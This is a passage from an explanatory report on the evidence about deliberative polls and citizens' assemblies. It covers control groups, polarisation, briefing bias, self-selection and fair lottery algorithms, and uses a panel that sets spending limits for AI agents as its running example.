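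Subtracting the control group's 4-point change assumes that participants would have changed by the same amount if they had stayed at home. Choosing participants by lottery from a pool of willing people, and using the rest as controls, would justify that assumption. Most deliberative polls recruit their controls in some other way, and people who will give up a weekend to talk about policy may be easier to persuade than people who won't. In a panel of 50, a change of 11 points is also only five or six people, which could easily be chance.

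Drop-outs can change the overall level of support even if nobody changes their mind. If 100 of the 300 opponents left on the first evening because they thought the event was biased, the 200 supporters would go from 40 to 50 per cent of the group. Researchers avoid this error by comparing each finisher's last answer with the same person's first one, but they don't know how the views of the people who left would have changed. A cautious analyst can assume that they wouldn't have changed, which here would cut the estimated change by a fifth.

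Even a perfect control group can show only that the event as a whole had an effect. The participants got an invitation, a briefing, small-group discussions, a chance to question experts, meals with strangers and a lot of attention from researchers, while the controls got none of these. The 11 points could come from any of them, including the pleasure of being asked for an opinion.

### America in One Room

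America in One Room, held in Dallas in September 2019, is the best-known deliberative poll with a control group. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that 526 registered voters from across the United States came for a long weekend and all but three finished. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants and 844 controls from its standing survey panel. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. Before and after the weekend, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

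The analysis concentrates on the 26 proposals that split the parties most sharply. On each, at least 15 per cent of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans at the other, and most of each party leaned towards its own extreme. The parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26. Compared with the controls, who hardly moved, the parties converged significantly on 20, including one proposal on which both ended up on the same side.

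| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 | 2.9 → 2.4 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 | 5.1 → 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 | 4.1 → 2.2 |
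| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

When the parties moved closer together, it was usually because both moved in the same direction and one moved further. On refugees, both moved in the liberal direction, Republicans more so. On the minimum wage, support fell in both parties, but more among Democrats. Democratic support for the newborns' bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. These are very large changes for one weekend, and they don't look like people repeating their party's line.

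Among participants who had started at 0 or 10, the parties converged on all 26 proposals. Some convergence was inevitable, because someone at 10 can only stay there or move down, and few people give exactly the same number twice. But the controls who started at 0 or 10 were subject to the same drift, and on every proposal the participants converged significantly more than the controls did.

Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. On a "thermometer" from 0 to 100, participating Democrats' average warmth towards Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6, while it fell from 21.8 to 21.1 among Democrats in the control group. Subtracting the control group's change gives an effect of nearly 14 points. The effect on Republicans' feelings about Democrats was about 15 points.

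### Ten months later

Most of the change in policy views did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) scored answers on the 26 divisive proposals from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but had risen back to 4.01 by July 2020. After the researchers accounted for changes in the control group's views over those ten months, the effect on policy views appeared to have disappeared.

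They argue that this doesn't matter for a public consultation, which is meant to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. That seems right for a single piece of advice, just as nobody expects jurors to remember the evidence a year after a trial. The argument seems weaker for a spending limit that will bind AI agents for years, since the panel's members may have stopped supporting it by the time it takes effect. The limit is no worse if they have merely forgotten the arguments, but it may need changing if they have since heard better ones. The follow-up surveys can't show which has happened, which is a reason to let later panels review a rule.

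More surprisingly, the follow-up found that in October 2020, a year after the weekend, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, while controls preferred him by only 3.8. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening" in which participants followed the campaign more closely, had more faith in their own opinions and kept learning about politics.

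Those 24 points can't be read as the effect of the weekend, because the groups already differed when it began. The share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 points higher among the controls, who were also somewhat more conservative. These differences stayed about the same in the later surveys, so drop-out didn't cause the gap, but a raw comparison of voting intentions includes them. To allow for the starting differences, the researchers built a model on the controls' votes and applied it to the participants. It underestimated support for Biden among those with middling policy views, so the weekend probably did have some effect. But when they traced the possible routes, the change in policy views over the weekend accounted for only about 2 points of extra support for Biden, and following the campaign or knowing more about politics accounted for almost none.

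The same team has since run a larger experiment with software as the moderator, described in Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues' *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*. Because Fishkin invented the method, a replication by researchers with no stake in it would be even more informative.

### Looking for the active ingredient

Researchers can test which part of a deliberative event changes minds by giving people the parts at different times. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues did this at a deliberative poll near New Haven, Connecticut, in 2002 (*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*). The 132 participants received a briefing on two local issues: how much service the airport should offer, and whether towns should share the property tax they collect from new businesses. On Saturday morning, half of the small groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport while the other half discussed the tax. Everyone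 then filled in the survey before swapping issues. At the time of that survey, the two halves had received the same invitation, briefing and attention, and differed only in which issue they had just discussed.

On the tax, the researchers measured how far people preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to keeping all the money local, on a scale from -1 to 1. Those who had discussed the tax moved towards sharing by 0.31, while those who had only received the briefing on it moved away from sharing by 0.01. By the end of the weekend, after its own session on the tax, the second group had moved towards sharing by 0.32.

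The effect of discussion was less clear for the airport. People who had discussed it moved by 0.17 and people who hadn't by 0.09, a difference small enough to be chance. Farrar and colleagues think most of the change happened before the weekend, while people were reading the briefing and talking to friends and family. They suggest that discussion changes views more on issues people haven't already argued about. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year but had mentioned tax sharing only seven times. Their explanation is plausible, and if it is right, we should expect large changes in views on something as unfamiliar as AI agents, but a comparison of two issues can't establish it.

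Fishkin and colleagues cite the New Haven experiment in support of their view that information alone changes few opinions. The results on the tax support this view, but the results on the airport don't really. The experiment also doesn't show whether the small groups or the experts changed people's opinions, since every session included both.

Discussion in New Haven had another benefit, which matters when a panel has more than two options. Suppose a third of a panel ranks "always ask" first, "ask above 100 euros" second and "report afterwards" last. Another third prefers asking above 100 euros, then reporting, then always asking. The last third prefers reporting, then always asking, then asking above 100 euros. In head-to-head votes, always asking beats the 100-euro rule, the 100-euro rule beats reporting, and reporting beats always asking, each by two to one, so the winner depends on the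 order in which the chair calls the votes.

Such a cycle can't arise if the options lie along a single line, say from most to least cautious, and everybody likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The last third breaks this pattern because it ranks the middle option below both extremes. In New Haven, people still disagreed about the answer, but more of them agreed on what the choice was about. The largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line rose from 52 to 80 per cent on the tax, and from 77 to 81 per cent on the airport.

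In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, Sanders (2012) used statistics to try to identify which part of deliberation changes people's views. Shortly before the European Parliament elections of 2009, 348 people from across the EU spent three days discussing immigration and climate change through interpreters. The control group began with 1,300 people, of whom 729 answered the final survey in August. Participants became more favourable to immigration, more willing to put the climate before economic growth, and more positive about the EU itself, which wasn't on the agenda.

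The climate question shows why controls matter. Between April and August, the participants' average rose from 5.87 to 6.32 on a scale of 0 to 10, but the controls' also rose, from 5.56 to 5.80. The participants therefore moved only 0.21 more than the controls, less than half of their total change. Using a fuller model that adjusts for people's backgrounds and starting views, Sanders estimates the effect at 0.37.

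Nearly all of the change that lasted through the summer, however, had happened before the participants began their discussions. They had already reached 6.29 when they arrived, rose to 6.65 by the end, and were back at 6.32 in August. Perhaps they had read the briefing, or had started following the news because they knew they would have to discuss it. Nobody interviewed the controls when the participants arrived, so it is hard to be sure. Views on immigration, by contrast, rose slowly throughout and kept rising afterwards.

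Sanders then tested five explanations for the effect:

- The people who came were of a kind that changes its mind easily.
- They learned more about politics.
- Their small group had a better discussion.
- They drifted towards the average view in their group.
- They found the briefing, the experts, the politicians or the other participants especially helpful.

None of the five explanations accounted for the effect. Reweighting the participants to resemble the controls in sex, education and interest in politics left the effect intact. The other four explanations implied 72 relationships to test. Only four were significant, and one of those ran in the opposite direction to the prediction. With 72 tests, three or four significant results would be expected by chance.

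Sanders's findings are compatible with the New Haven result. Farrar and colleagues changed what people discussed and observed the effect, whereas Sanders asked why some participants moved more than others. If the experts had moved everybody by half a point, comparing participants with one another would not have revealed it. His measures were also rough. He had to rely on participants' own ratings of the quality of discussion, because the project could afford a proper content analysis for only seven of the 25 groups. His failure to find a mechanism is therefore weak evidence that none of the five was at work, but it is a good reason to distrust confident explanations of why deliberation changes minds.

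### Whether groups go to extremes

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, has long warned that discussion can make people more extreme. According to his "law of group polarization", a group that leans one way before a discussion will lean further that way afterwards. Its members hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they adjust their views to keep the good opinion of the others. For example, if six people who have all lost money through an AI agent's mistakes discuss what agents should be allowed to do, they will hear mostly about those losses and very little about the time agents can save.

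Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied deliberation among 63 people in Colorado. Groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and groups from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. Opinion within the groups became more uniform, and the gap between participants from the two cities widened.

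Deliberative polls have produced quite different results. Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, examined 21 of them, covering some 2,600 pairings of a small group with an issue. They looked for homogenisation (members' views converging), polarisation (the group's average moving towards the nearer end of the scale) and domination (the average moving towards the views of socially advantaged members, such as men or the better educated). They found no strong or regular pattern of any of the three. If anything, members' views converged slightly and the groups became slightly more moderate.

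An average over thousands of cases can hide some groups that went badly wrong in opposite directions, so a regular pattern does not show that any given group is safe. The test for domination is also narrow. If a confident payments engineer talked for half the session but did not persuade the others, this would not count as domination, though the others might reasonably feel that nobody had listened to them.

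The most obvious reason for the clash is that the Colorado study deliberately grouped like-minded people, while deliberative polls assign people to groups at random, so most groups contain both sides. But the events also differed in other ways. Deliberative polls provide a briefing with arguments for and against, moderators who make sure the group covers both, and experts who disagree. The Colorado groups had to try to agree on a common position, which participants in deliberative polls are never asked to do.

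Fishkin and colleagues also partly credit their confidential questionnaires, since people who never have to announce a final view are under less pressure to go along with the group. But confidentiality can't be enough by itself. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie report that liberals and conservatives who deliberated in separate groups became more extreme even in their anonymous answers.

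Other experiments help to separate the effects of these differences. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) studied a large American event on the federal budget that seated people at random, so some tables leaned further left or right than others. The changes in participants' views did not follow Sunstein's law of group polarisation. In Finland, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä grouped people who agreed about immigration, but gave them a briefing, a facilitator and rules of discussion. These groups did not polarise either. Good procedure can apparently make up for a one-sided group, at least some of the time, and organisers can provide it even when random selection produces such a group.

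This evidence is less reassuring for citizens' assemblies, because most of it comes from events where nobody had to agree on a text. Luskin and colleagues note that collective decision-making "may alter the discussion's effects". A panel that writes a rule for AI agents has to settle on a wording, and members may give way because time is running out and everyone else has agreed. A secret survey after the final vote would show how many did.

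### What the briefing can do

A control group does not correct for a slanted briefing. The controls never read the briefing, so the measured effect includes any influence the slant has on participants. In the invented poll, all 11 points could come from a vivid first page about a pensioner whose agent paid a fraudster.

Advisers with opposing views vetted the briefing for America in One Room, but opinion on immigration still moved heavily in one direction. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge the shift and say they made every effort to present both sides. The shift doesn't prove bias, because a fair hearing ought to move people towards whichever side has the better arguments. Participants moved to the right on the economy that same weekend, so the organisers can't have tilted everything to the left. But each topic had its own section of the briefing and its own experts, any of which could have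 been tilted.

Discussion can correct the effect of slanted information if some members of the group have heard a different account. The political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson showed this in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), an experiment on campaign finance reform. Some people read an article that stressed free speech, while others read one that stressed the influence of special interests, and their opinions moved in different directions. The difference persisted when people talked with others who had read the same article, but disappeared when they talked in groups that included readers of both.

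Panels normally give every member the same briefing, which makes them more like the groups in which the slant persisted. The comparison isn't exact, because members also bring their own experience and can question experts who disagree. But few members will have much experience with a subject like AI agents, so the briefing probably supplies most of what they know about it.

Organisers can test directly, and at little expense, whether the wording of a briefing changes a panel's views. They write two versions that the advisers accept as fair, perhaps one beginning with the hours that agents save and the other with the payments they get wrong. Each version goes to half of the small groups, chosen at random. If 55 per cent of one half and 54 per cent of the other then want a 100-euro limit, the wording hardly mattered. If the figures are 62 and 48, the panel has no stable answer, and a regulator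 should know that before adopting one. The halves can then meet and discuss what they read, which on Druckman and Nelson's evidence should help to cancel any remaining slant.

### What a change of view proves

When participants change their views and comparable controls don't, something about the event caused the change. The size of the effect doesn't show whether participants were right to change their minds, because a good teacher and a good salesman can both move opinion by 11 points.

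Learning is better evidence. In New Haven, the share of correct answers on a short factual quiz rose from 37 to 59 per cent, and people learned most about the issue they had just discussed. On the tax, they also changed their minds most when they were learning most, as one would hope if reasons were changing their views. But Sanders found that the participants who learned more about politics didn't change their views more than the rest. A briefing can also mislead people using only true facts, for example by giving ten about fraud and two about convenience.

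A lack of change proves just as little. Someone who came into the weekend wanting agents to ask permission, and still wants that after hearing the best case against it, has a better-founded opinion than before. Comparing average opinions won't detect this improvement. Detecting it would require questions about reasons, such as whether members can state the strongest argument against their own position.

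A biased briefing matters more to a regulator when the result is close. In the invented poll, deliberation raised support for the limit from 40 to 55 per cent. If the briefing had added 6 points, a fairer one would have left support at 49 per cent, and the panel would have rejected the limit. A result of 80 per cent would still have been a majority without the briefing's effect, even if that effect were several times as large.

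## Who takes part, and how well panels represent the public

A regulator who wants to know what the public would think about AI agents after studying them needs a panel that resembles the public, as well as a fair briefing. If the panel is unrepresentative, the regulator learns only how its members responded to the briefing.

### From the invitation to the pool

Organisers need a list of the population to invite people at random. Official registers are usually the best lists, but Spada and Peixoto note in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* (2025) that even these may leave out immigrants, homeless people and people who don't vote. In Germany, where municipalities keep the registers, organisers first sample towns, then invite residents of those towns. This practice prompted *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025).

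About half the cases in the OECD's database give no acceptance rate. In the 343 that do, Spada and Peixoto found that the median share of invited people who volunteered was 4 per cent, and nine cases in ten were below 11 per cent. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because organisers count different things. Recruiters for the UK's Citizens' Assembly on Brexit in 2017 contacted 5,000 people, of whom 2,742 were interested in principle and 1,155 agreed to join the pool, so the acceptance rate was 55 or 23 per cent, depending on which group is counted. A rate based on a standing survey panel can look higher still, because it excludes everyone who refused to join that panel.

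Austria's Good Council of 2024 drew volunteers at a much higher rate than the median, but most of the people invited still didn't volunteer. The heiress Marlene Engelhorn set it up to discuss wealth inequality and give away 25 million euros. Of the 10,000 residents invited, about 1,420 volunteered and 50 got a seat, according to *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers know little about why people refuse to take part. Spada and Peixoto cite a 2017 study by the political scientist Vincent Jacquet, which identified six reasons: absorption in private life, feeling unqualified, dislike of public meetings, clashing appointments, alienation from politics, and a belief that panels change nothing. People who have given up on politics probably think differently from everyone else, so their absence is more worrying than that of people with clashing appointments,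 whose views may be typical.

### How far luck alone can mislead

Even if everyone invited came, a random panel would still differ from the public by chance. The usual measure is the 95 per cent margin of error, the distance from the true figure within which about 95 in 100 random samples would fall. For n people it is at most 0.98 divided by the square root of n, which is about 15 percentage points for 40 people (the median panel size in the OECD's database), 6 for 250 and 4 for 503. If half the public wanted AI agents to ask before every payment, a random panel of 40 could easily start with anywhere from 35 to 65 per cent in favour.

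A random panel can miss small groups entirely. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population will be missing from a panel of 40 about 13 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 40), and a group of 1 per cent about 67 per cent of the time. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) presents permanent assemblies as a chance to represent more groups over time. Repeated selection does help, since ten successive panels of 40 would all miss the 1 per cent group only about 2 per cent of the time. But this does little for blind shoppers if the panel on shopping agents has no blind members.

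Quotas can guarantee seats for the groups they name, but not for every combination of traits. A panel can have the right number of women and the right number of people over 65 but no women over 65. Spada and Peixoto calculate that with sex and four other traits of five categories each, a panel would need at least 1,250 members to include one person of every combination.

All of this concerns members' opinions when they arrive. Once they start talking, they influence one another, and one persuasive member can sway the whole panel. Spada and Peixoto therefore argue that a panel's conclusion is a single result, however many members it has, and that estimating what the whole public would decide would require combining the results of several independent panels. They knew of nobody who had done this. It would be feasible for a bounded question such as a spending limit. If four panels of 40 chose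 80, 100, 100 and 120 euros, a regulator could be much more confident in the result than after one panel of 160.

### What a selection algorithm does

Organisers can turn an unrepresentative pool of volunteers into a balanced panel only by giving some volunteers a better chance of a seat than others, whatever selection algorithm they use. Suppose 200 graduates and 100 non-graduates volunteer for 30 seats in a country where a third of adults have degrees. The panel needs 10 graduates and 20 non-graduates, so each graduate has a 5 per cent chance of a seat and each non-graduate has a 20 per cent chance.

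Some inequality in volunteers' chances of selection is avoidable, though. Suppose a panel of two must include exactly one woman and exactly one graduate, and there are four volunteers: a female graduate, a male graduate, a female non-graduate and a male non-graduate. The female graduate can be paired only with the male non-graduate, and the male graduate only with the female non-graduate. Software that always chose the first pair would meet both quotas but give the other two volunteers no chance of selection. Tossing a coin to choose between the pairs would give all four a 50 per cent chance.

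Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, found that software in real use had been making the first kind of mistake. LEGACY, a program used by the UK's Sortition Foundation, picked members one at a time and avoided choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. It usually found a valid panel, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of being picked. Their replacement, LEXIMIN, works out those chances before it draws a panel. It starts with a short list of valid panels and finds the fairest way to draw one of them, which means giving the least likely volunteer the highest possible chance, then the second least likely, and so on. It then searches for another valid panel that would make the draw fairer, adds it to the list and recalculates, until no further panel would help.

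They compared the two programs on data from ten real panels, including these four.

| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| of by for* | 321 | 30 | 9.3% | at most 0.03% | 4.7% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

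The people LEGACY nearly always passed over had several traits that were common among volunteers. Their chance of selection was typically less than a hundredth of the average. They could not have made up for this by volunteering more often, because with response rates of 2 to 5 per cent, nobody can volunteer 100 times as often as the average person.

LEXIMIN also allows a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organisers convert its odds into 1,000 numbered panels, some of them duplicates, and lottery machines picked the three digits of the selected panel's number. Each volunteer could look up how many panels included them, so someone on 47 panels knew their chance of selection was 4.7 per cent. A public draw is a safeguard for a panel on AI agents, since a company that paid for the panel would otherwise face suspicion of having chosen its members.

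Giving volunteers a fair chance of selection doesn't make the process fair to all citizens, because some groups are less likely to volunteer. An earlier paper, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues' *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), tries to equalise everyone's overall chance of a seat by estimating how likely each volunteer was to accept an invitation. A volunteer from a group that accepts half as often as another should get roughly twice the chance of being selected. The estimates rely on traits that organisers record and can compare with population surveys, so they can't correct for differences in unrecorded traits.

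Mathematicians still disagree about the best way to draw a panel. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes drawing uniformly from all the panels that meet the quotas, so that the quotas determine everyone's odds and the algorithm's designer has no further choices to make. Some volunteers may then have lower chances than they would under LEXIMIN. Some could also improve their chances by lying. In the example of the 300 volunteers, a graduate who denied having a degree would raise her chance from 5 to about 20 per cent. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) therefore judges algorithms partly by how much anyone can gain by misreporting.

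### Why quotas don't cure self-selection

Quotas balance a panel only on the traits that organisers measure. Suppose half the public wants AI agents to ask before every payment, and the other half would rather not be bothered. Organisers invite 10,000 people, 5,000 from each side. Four per cent of the cautious group accept, but only 2 per cent of the other group, so the pool contains 200 cautious people and 100 others. If the two groups have the same mix of ages, sexes and education, quotas on those traits won't correct the imbalance, and a panel of 40 will have about 27 cautious members and 13 others.

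A bigger panel doesn't reduce the error from self-selection. With 503 members, the margin of error from chance falls to 4 points, but the error from self-selection is still 17. Quotas reduce it where opinions vary with background. If cautious people were mostly over 60, and older people volunteered more, an age quota would remove much of that error.

People's backgrounds are often poor predictors of their opinions. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drew panels of 40 from a pool of 1,151 British survey respondents, using different quotas. They measured how many panel members would have to be replaced for the panel's concern about climate change to match the pool's. With no quotas, the average was 3.8. Quotas on seven demographic traits left it at 3.8, and adding quotas for political party reduced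 it only to 3.6, even though party and climate concern were moderately correlated. A quota on climate concern itself reduced it to 1.4. The experiment compared each panel with the pool it came from, so it measured only mismatches that arose by chance in the draw. A real pool of volunteers would usually be unrepresentative of the public before the draw began.

### How participants differ from everyone else

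Background quotas are effective at making panels demographically representative. In *Sortition and its Principles*, Gąsiorowska (2023) reviewed 29 European assemblies from 2020 and 2021 and found that almost all matched their populations demographically, although some were far from giving people an equal chance of selection. Lisbon's assembly, which had no such quotas, drew more white-collar workers and better-educated people, according to *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?*.

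Political interest is harder to balance. Talukder and Paulis, in *Reconsidering Diversity*, compared panel members with the general population in Luxembourg, the UK and Poland. Members were more interested in politics, whatever their social background, and politically engaged people held different views from others on the subjects the panels discussed.

The Good Council provides the most detailed comparison, because Disslbacher and colleagues surveyed its members, volunteers who didn't get a seat, and a sample of the population. They scored support for taxing wealth and inheritances from 0 (neither) to 1 (both). The population averaged 0.76. After adjustment for background, the unselected volunteers scored 0.11 higher than the population and the members 0.14 higher. Since taking part had no measurable effect on this score, the members' higher support was almost certainly due to who volunteered.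 The council differed from the population in this way even though it closely matched it across 35 categories, including some attitudes.

The volunteers were also more politically active than the public, by 0.11 on a scale of 0 to 1, but the members were hardly more active than the public. The lottery and its quotas may have corrected for activism without correcting for views on tax, or the 36 members who answered may have been unusual. Volunteers resembled the population in political efficacy, meaning how competent people feel in politics and how responsive they think the system is to them. These comparisons are rough because only 305 of the 1,374 unselected volunteers joined the study and the population sample wasn't random.

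A council that an heiress set up to redistribute her money was likely to attract people who favour redistribution. Similarly, an invitation to discuss AI agents could attract enthusiasts, or people who recently lost money because of one. Organisers could leave the subject off the invitation, but fewer people might then agree to spend a weekend on it.

### Pay, outreach and quotas on opinion

Kyle Redman of the newDemocracy Foundation, which designs panels, responds to these criticisms in *How representative is it really?* (2023), an exchange of views with Spada and Peixoto. He recommends better pay and help with transport and care. His foundation had proposed paying 3,000 Australian dollars for eight weekend meetings. The Good Council paid 1,200 euros per weekend and provided childcare and interpreters. This may explain much of its high response, but its members also knew they would decide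 where 25 million euros went.

Redman also expects more people to accept invitations once panels have a record of influencing decisions, and the OECD names commitment by public decision-makers as a key reason for high response rates. Acceptance rates across countries don't follow a clear pattern. Spada and Peixoto report rates of 10 and 7.5 per cent for two assemblies in Ireland, which has held several, and 3 per cent for one in Belgium, but 44 per cent in Georgia and 17.5 per cent in Bologna, where assemblies were almost unknown.

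A higher response rate is useful only if it brings in the people who were staying away. If acceptance rose from 4 to 40 per cent among people who are cautious about agents, and from 2 to 20 per cent among others, two thirds of the volunteers would still be cautious. Rates of 14 and 12 per cent would bring the cautious share down to 54 per cent. Organisers who raise the pay should therefore check who agreed to take part because of it. Even compulsory service doesn't fully solve the problem, since Spada and Peixoto note that American juries, where service is mandatory, still overrepresent white, older and more educated people.

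Targeted outreach addresses the gap more directly. When a planning process in Vancouver failed to recruit renters, the organisers of a 2014 citizens' assembly in the Grandview-Woodland district reserved places for them. A panel on AI agents that pay bills could reserve places for people who run out of money before payday and recruit them through debt advisers.

Panels can also set quotas on opinion. Kalayci and colleagues asked people which of two invented candidates would better represent them on a climate assembly. Respondents gave more weight to shared party and shared concern about climate change than to any demographic trait. Opinion quotas suit climate change, where surveys have tracked views for decades. They are harder to set for AI agents, because many people have no settled view for a quota to match, and the wording of the question could decide who gets a seat. They are also easier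 to cheat than an age quota, since nobody can check whether a volunteer is really worried about agents. A quota on something more stable, such as whether people let software handle their money at all, might work better.

Redman's other defence is to require 80 per cent support for a recommendation, which would leave a majority even if the sample were off by almost 30 points. This protects against an unlucky draw but, as Spada and Peixoto point out, it doesn't help if the missing people would have made an argument that changed everyone's mind. A high threshold also favours whatever happens when the panel fails to agree, which for AI agents would usually be the company's default.

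Spada and Peixoto would stop justifying panels by how closely they resemble the public. They would rather use panels to fix known failures of inclusion and to keep organised groups from taking over. They cite an Obama White House online forum where the public voted on which questions the president should answer. After a campaign by a pressure group, seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalising marijuana. Choosing participants by lottery makes such capture much harder, which is a strong reason to prefer a panel to an open consultation on AI agents. This resistance to capture is enough to justify asking a panel for advice. It is not enough to support Fishkin's claim that a panel shows what the whole public would think, and a panel of 40 drawn from the 4 per cent who volunteered can't support that claim on a close question.

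### Who gets heard in the room

Being on a panel doesn't guarantee that a person will be heard. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population can expect two seats on a panel of 40. If the panel splits into five tables of eight, at least three tables will have nobody from that group, and its two members will probably be at different tables, each outnumbered seven to one.

EU-CIEMBLY, an EU-funded research project, is testing ways to deal with this. Its policy brief warns that assemblies can reinforce existing inequalities if they ignore how disadvantages such as poverty, disability and migration status combine, according to *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens’ assemblies* (2026), an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The project trains facilitators to value different ways of communicating, notice who holds power in the discussion, and examine their own assumptions.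 A member who explains a problem through a story about her mother's bank account should then be taken as seriously as one who cites statistics.

The project planned three pilots. In Colchester, England, affected communities helped set the agenda of a local assembly that finished in early 2026. A national pilot focuses on recruitment and content, and a transnational one brings together people from across Europe who face insecure housing, in their own group rather than a general panel. Meeting separately can give people confidence and time to work out what they want, but like-minded groups can become more extreme unless organisers give them a balanced briefing and good facilitation. Blind users of shopping agents, for example, could meet on their own first and then take their conclusions to the full panel.

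The brief also calls for childcare, transport, digital training and regular checks on whether members can take part fully. CORDIS gives no figures on whether any of this changed who spoke or whose proposals were kept. Organisers could find out by recording speaking time and privately asking members after each session whether the others took their points seriously.

### Online panels and agents that cross borders

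Meeting online spares members the journey and makes it cheaper to bring together hundreds of people, but it leaves out anyone without a decent connection, a suitable device or the confidence to use them. An age quota doesn't solve this, because the seats for people over 75 will go to those who are comfortable on video calls, and they may well be more relaxed about AI agents than others their age. People who are offline still have a stake in the rules, because a landlord's or clinic's AI agent may deal with them whether they like it or not. Organisers can invite people by post, lend them tablets and train them, or let them join from a library with someone on hand to help. Pollsters often correct for missing people by giving more weight to the answers of similar people, but panel members expect one vote each.

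A single agent can also act in dozens of countries, and no register lists the people it affects. Its maker could draw a panel from its customer list, but that would leave out people who aren't customers, such as a shopkeeper in Nairobi whose orders the agent cancels. Spada and Peixoto report that the organisers of one global citizens' assembly, who had no world register, used satellite images to distribute invitations at random. Even with a perfect worldwide lottery, a panel of 100 would include no Kenyans about half the time, because Kenya has about 0.7 per cent of the world's population.

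Reserving seats for each country solves that problem but leaves each country with a small sample. A panel of 250 from five countries has 50 members from each, so the margin of error for any one country is 14 percentage points. The EU-wide deliberative poll of 2009 averaged only 13 members per country.

Organisers must also decide how to divide seats among countries. Suppose 80 per cent of Belgian members wanted to let agents cancel orders without asking, and 80 per cent of Kenyan members didn't. Equal numbers of seats would produce a tie, while seats in proportion to population would produce a majority of about 70 per cent against. If nearly all the agent's customers were Belgian, seats in proportion to customers would produce a majority of nearly 80 per cent in favour. The organisers should choose the rule before anyone surveys the members, because afterwards everyone will know which side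 each rule favours.

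## Survey experiments on whether other citizens accept a panel's decision

Even with a good lottery, nearly everyone subject to a limit on AI agents will have had no part in the panel that proposed it. Lafont argues that these outsiders would be deferring blindly to the panel. To study whether outsiders see such panels as legitimate, researchers have mostly asked people to judge hypothetical ones.

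### How people judge invented panels

In a vignette experiment, each respondent reads a randomly assigned version of a short story about how a decision was made. One version might say that parliament alone decided that AI agents must ask before paying more than 100 euros, and another that a citizen panel recommended the rule first. If the second group rates the decision half a point fairer on average, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, then mentioning the panel caused the difference.

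A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. The respondent sees two hypothetical panels side by side, for example one with 500 members that only gives advice and one with 20 members whose decision is final, and picks one. A computer sets every feature at random, so large panels are no more likely than small ones to have binding power. If respondents pick 53 per cent of the large panels and 47 per cent of the small ones, the effect of size is 6 percentage points. Because respondents must pick one, these figures can't show whether they want a panel at all. An average effect of 6 points could come from many people who care a little about size or a few who care a lot.

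### Size, majorities and binding power

For *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024) ran the same conjoint experiment in the United States, Ireland and Finland. About 2,000 people in each country watched a video about "citizens' forums", read arguments about how to design them, and then chose one panel from each of five pairs of invented panels. The supplement gives the effect of each design feature across all 60,570 panels.

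| Feature of the panel | Compared with | Change in how often respondents picked it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear majority (about 71%) | Narrow majority (about 52%) | +6.2 |
| About 500 members | About 20 members | +5.8 |
| Politicians, officials and stakeholders join the discussion | Citizens only | +5.7 |
| Result matches the respondent's own view | Result doesn't match | +5.6 |
| Recommendation goes to a referendum | Advice to elected officials | +1.9 |
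| Considers all interests | Decides quickly | +0.3 (could be chance) |
| Government convenes it | Think tank or charity convenes it | -0.8 (could be chance) |
| Anyone can sign up | Lottery | -2.7 |
| Topic is immigration | Topic is climate change | -3.5 |
| Binding decision | Advice to elected officials | -4.1 |

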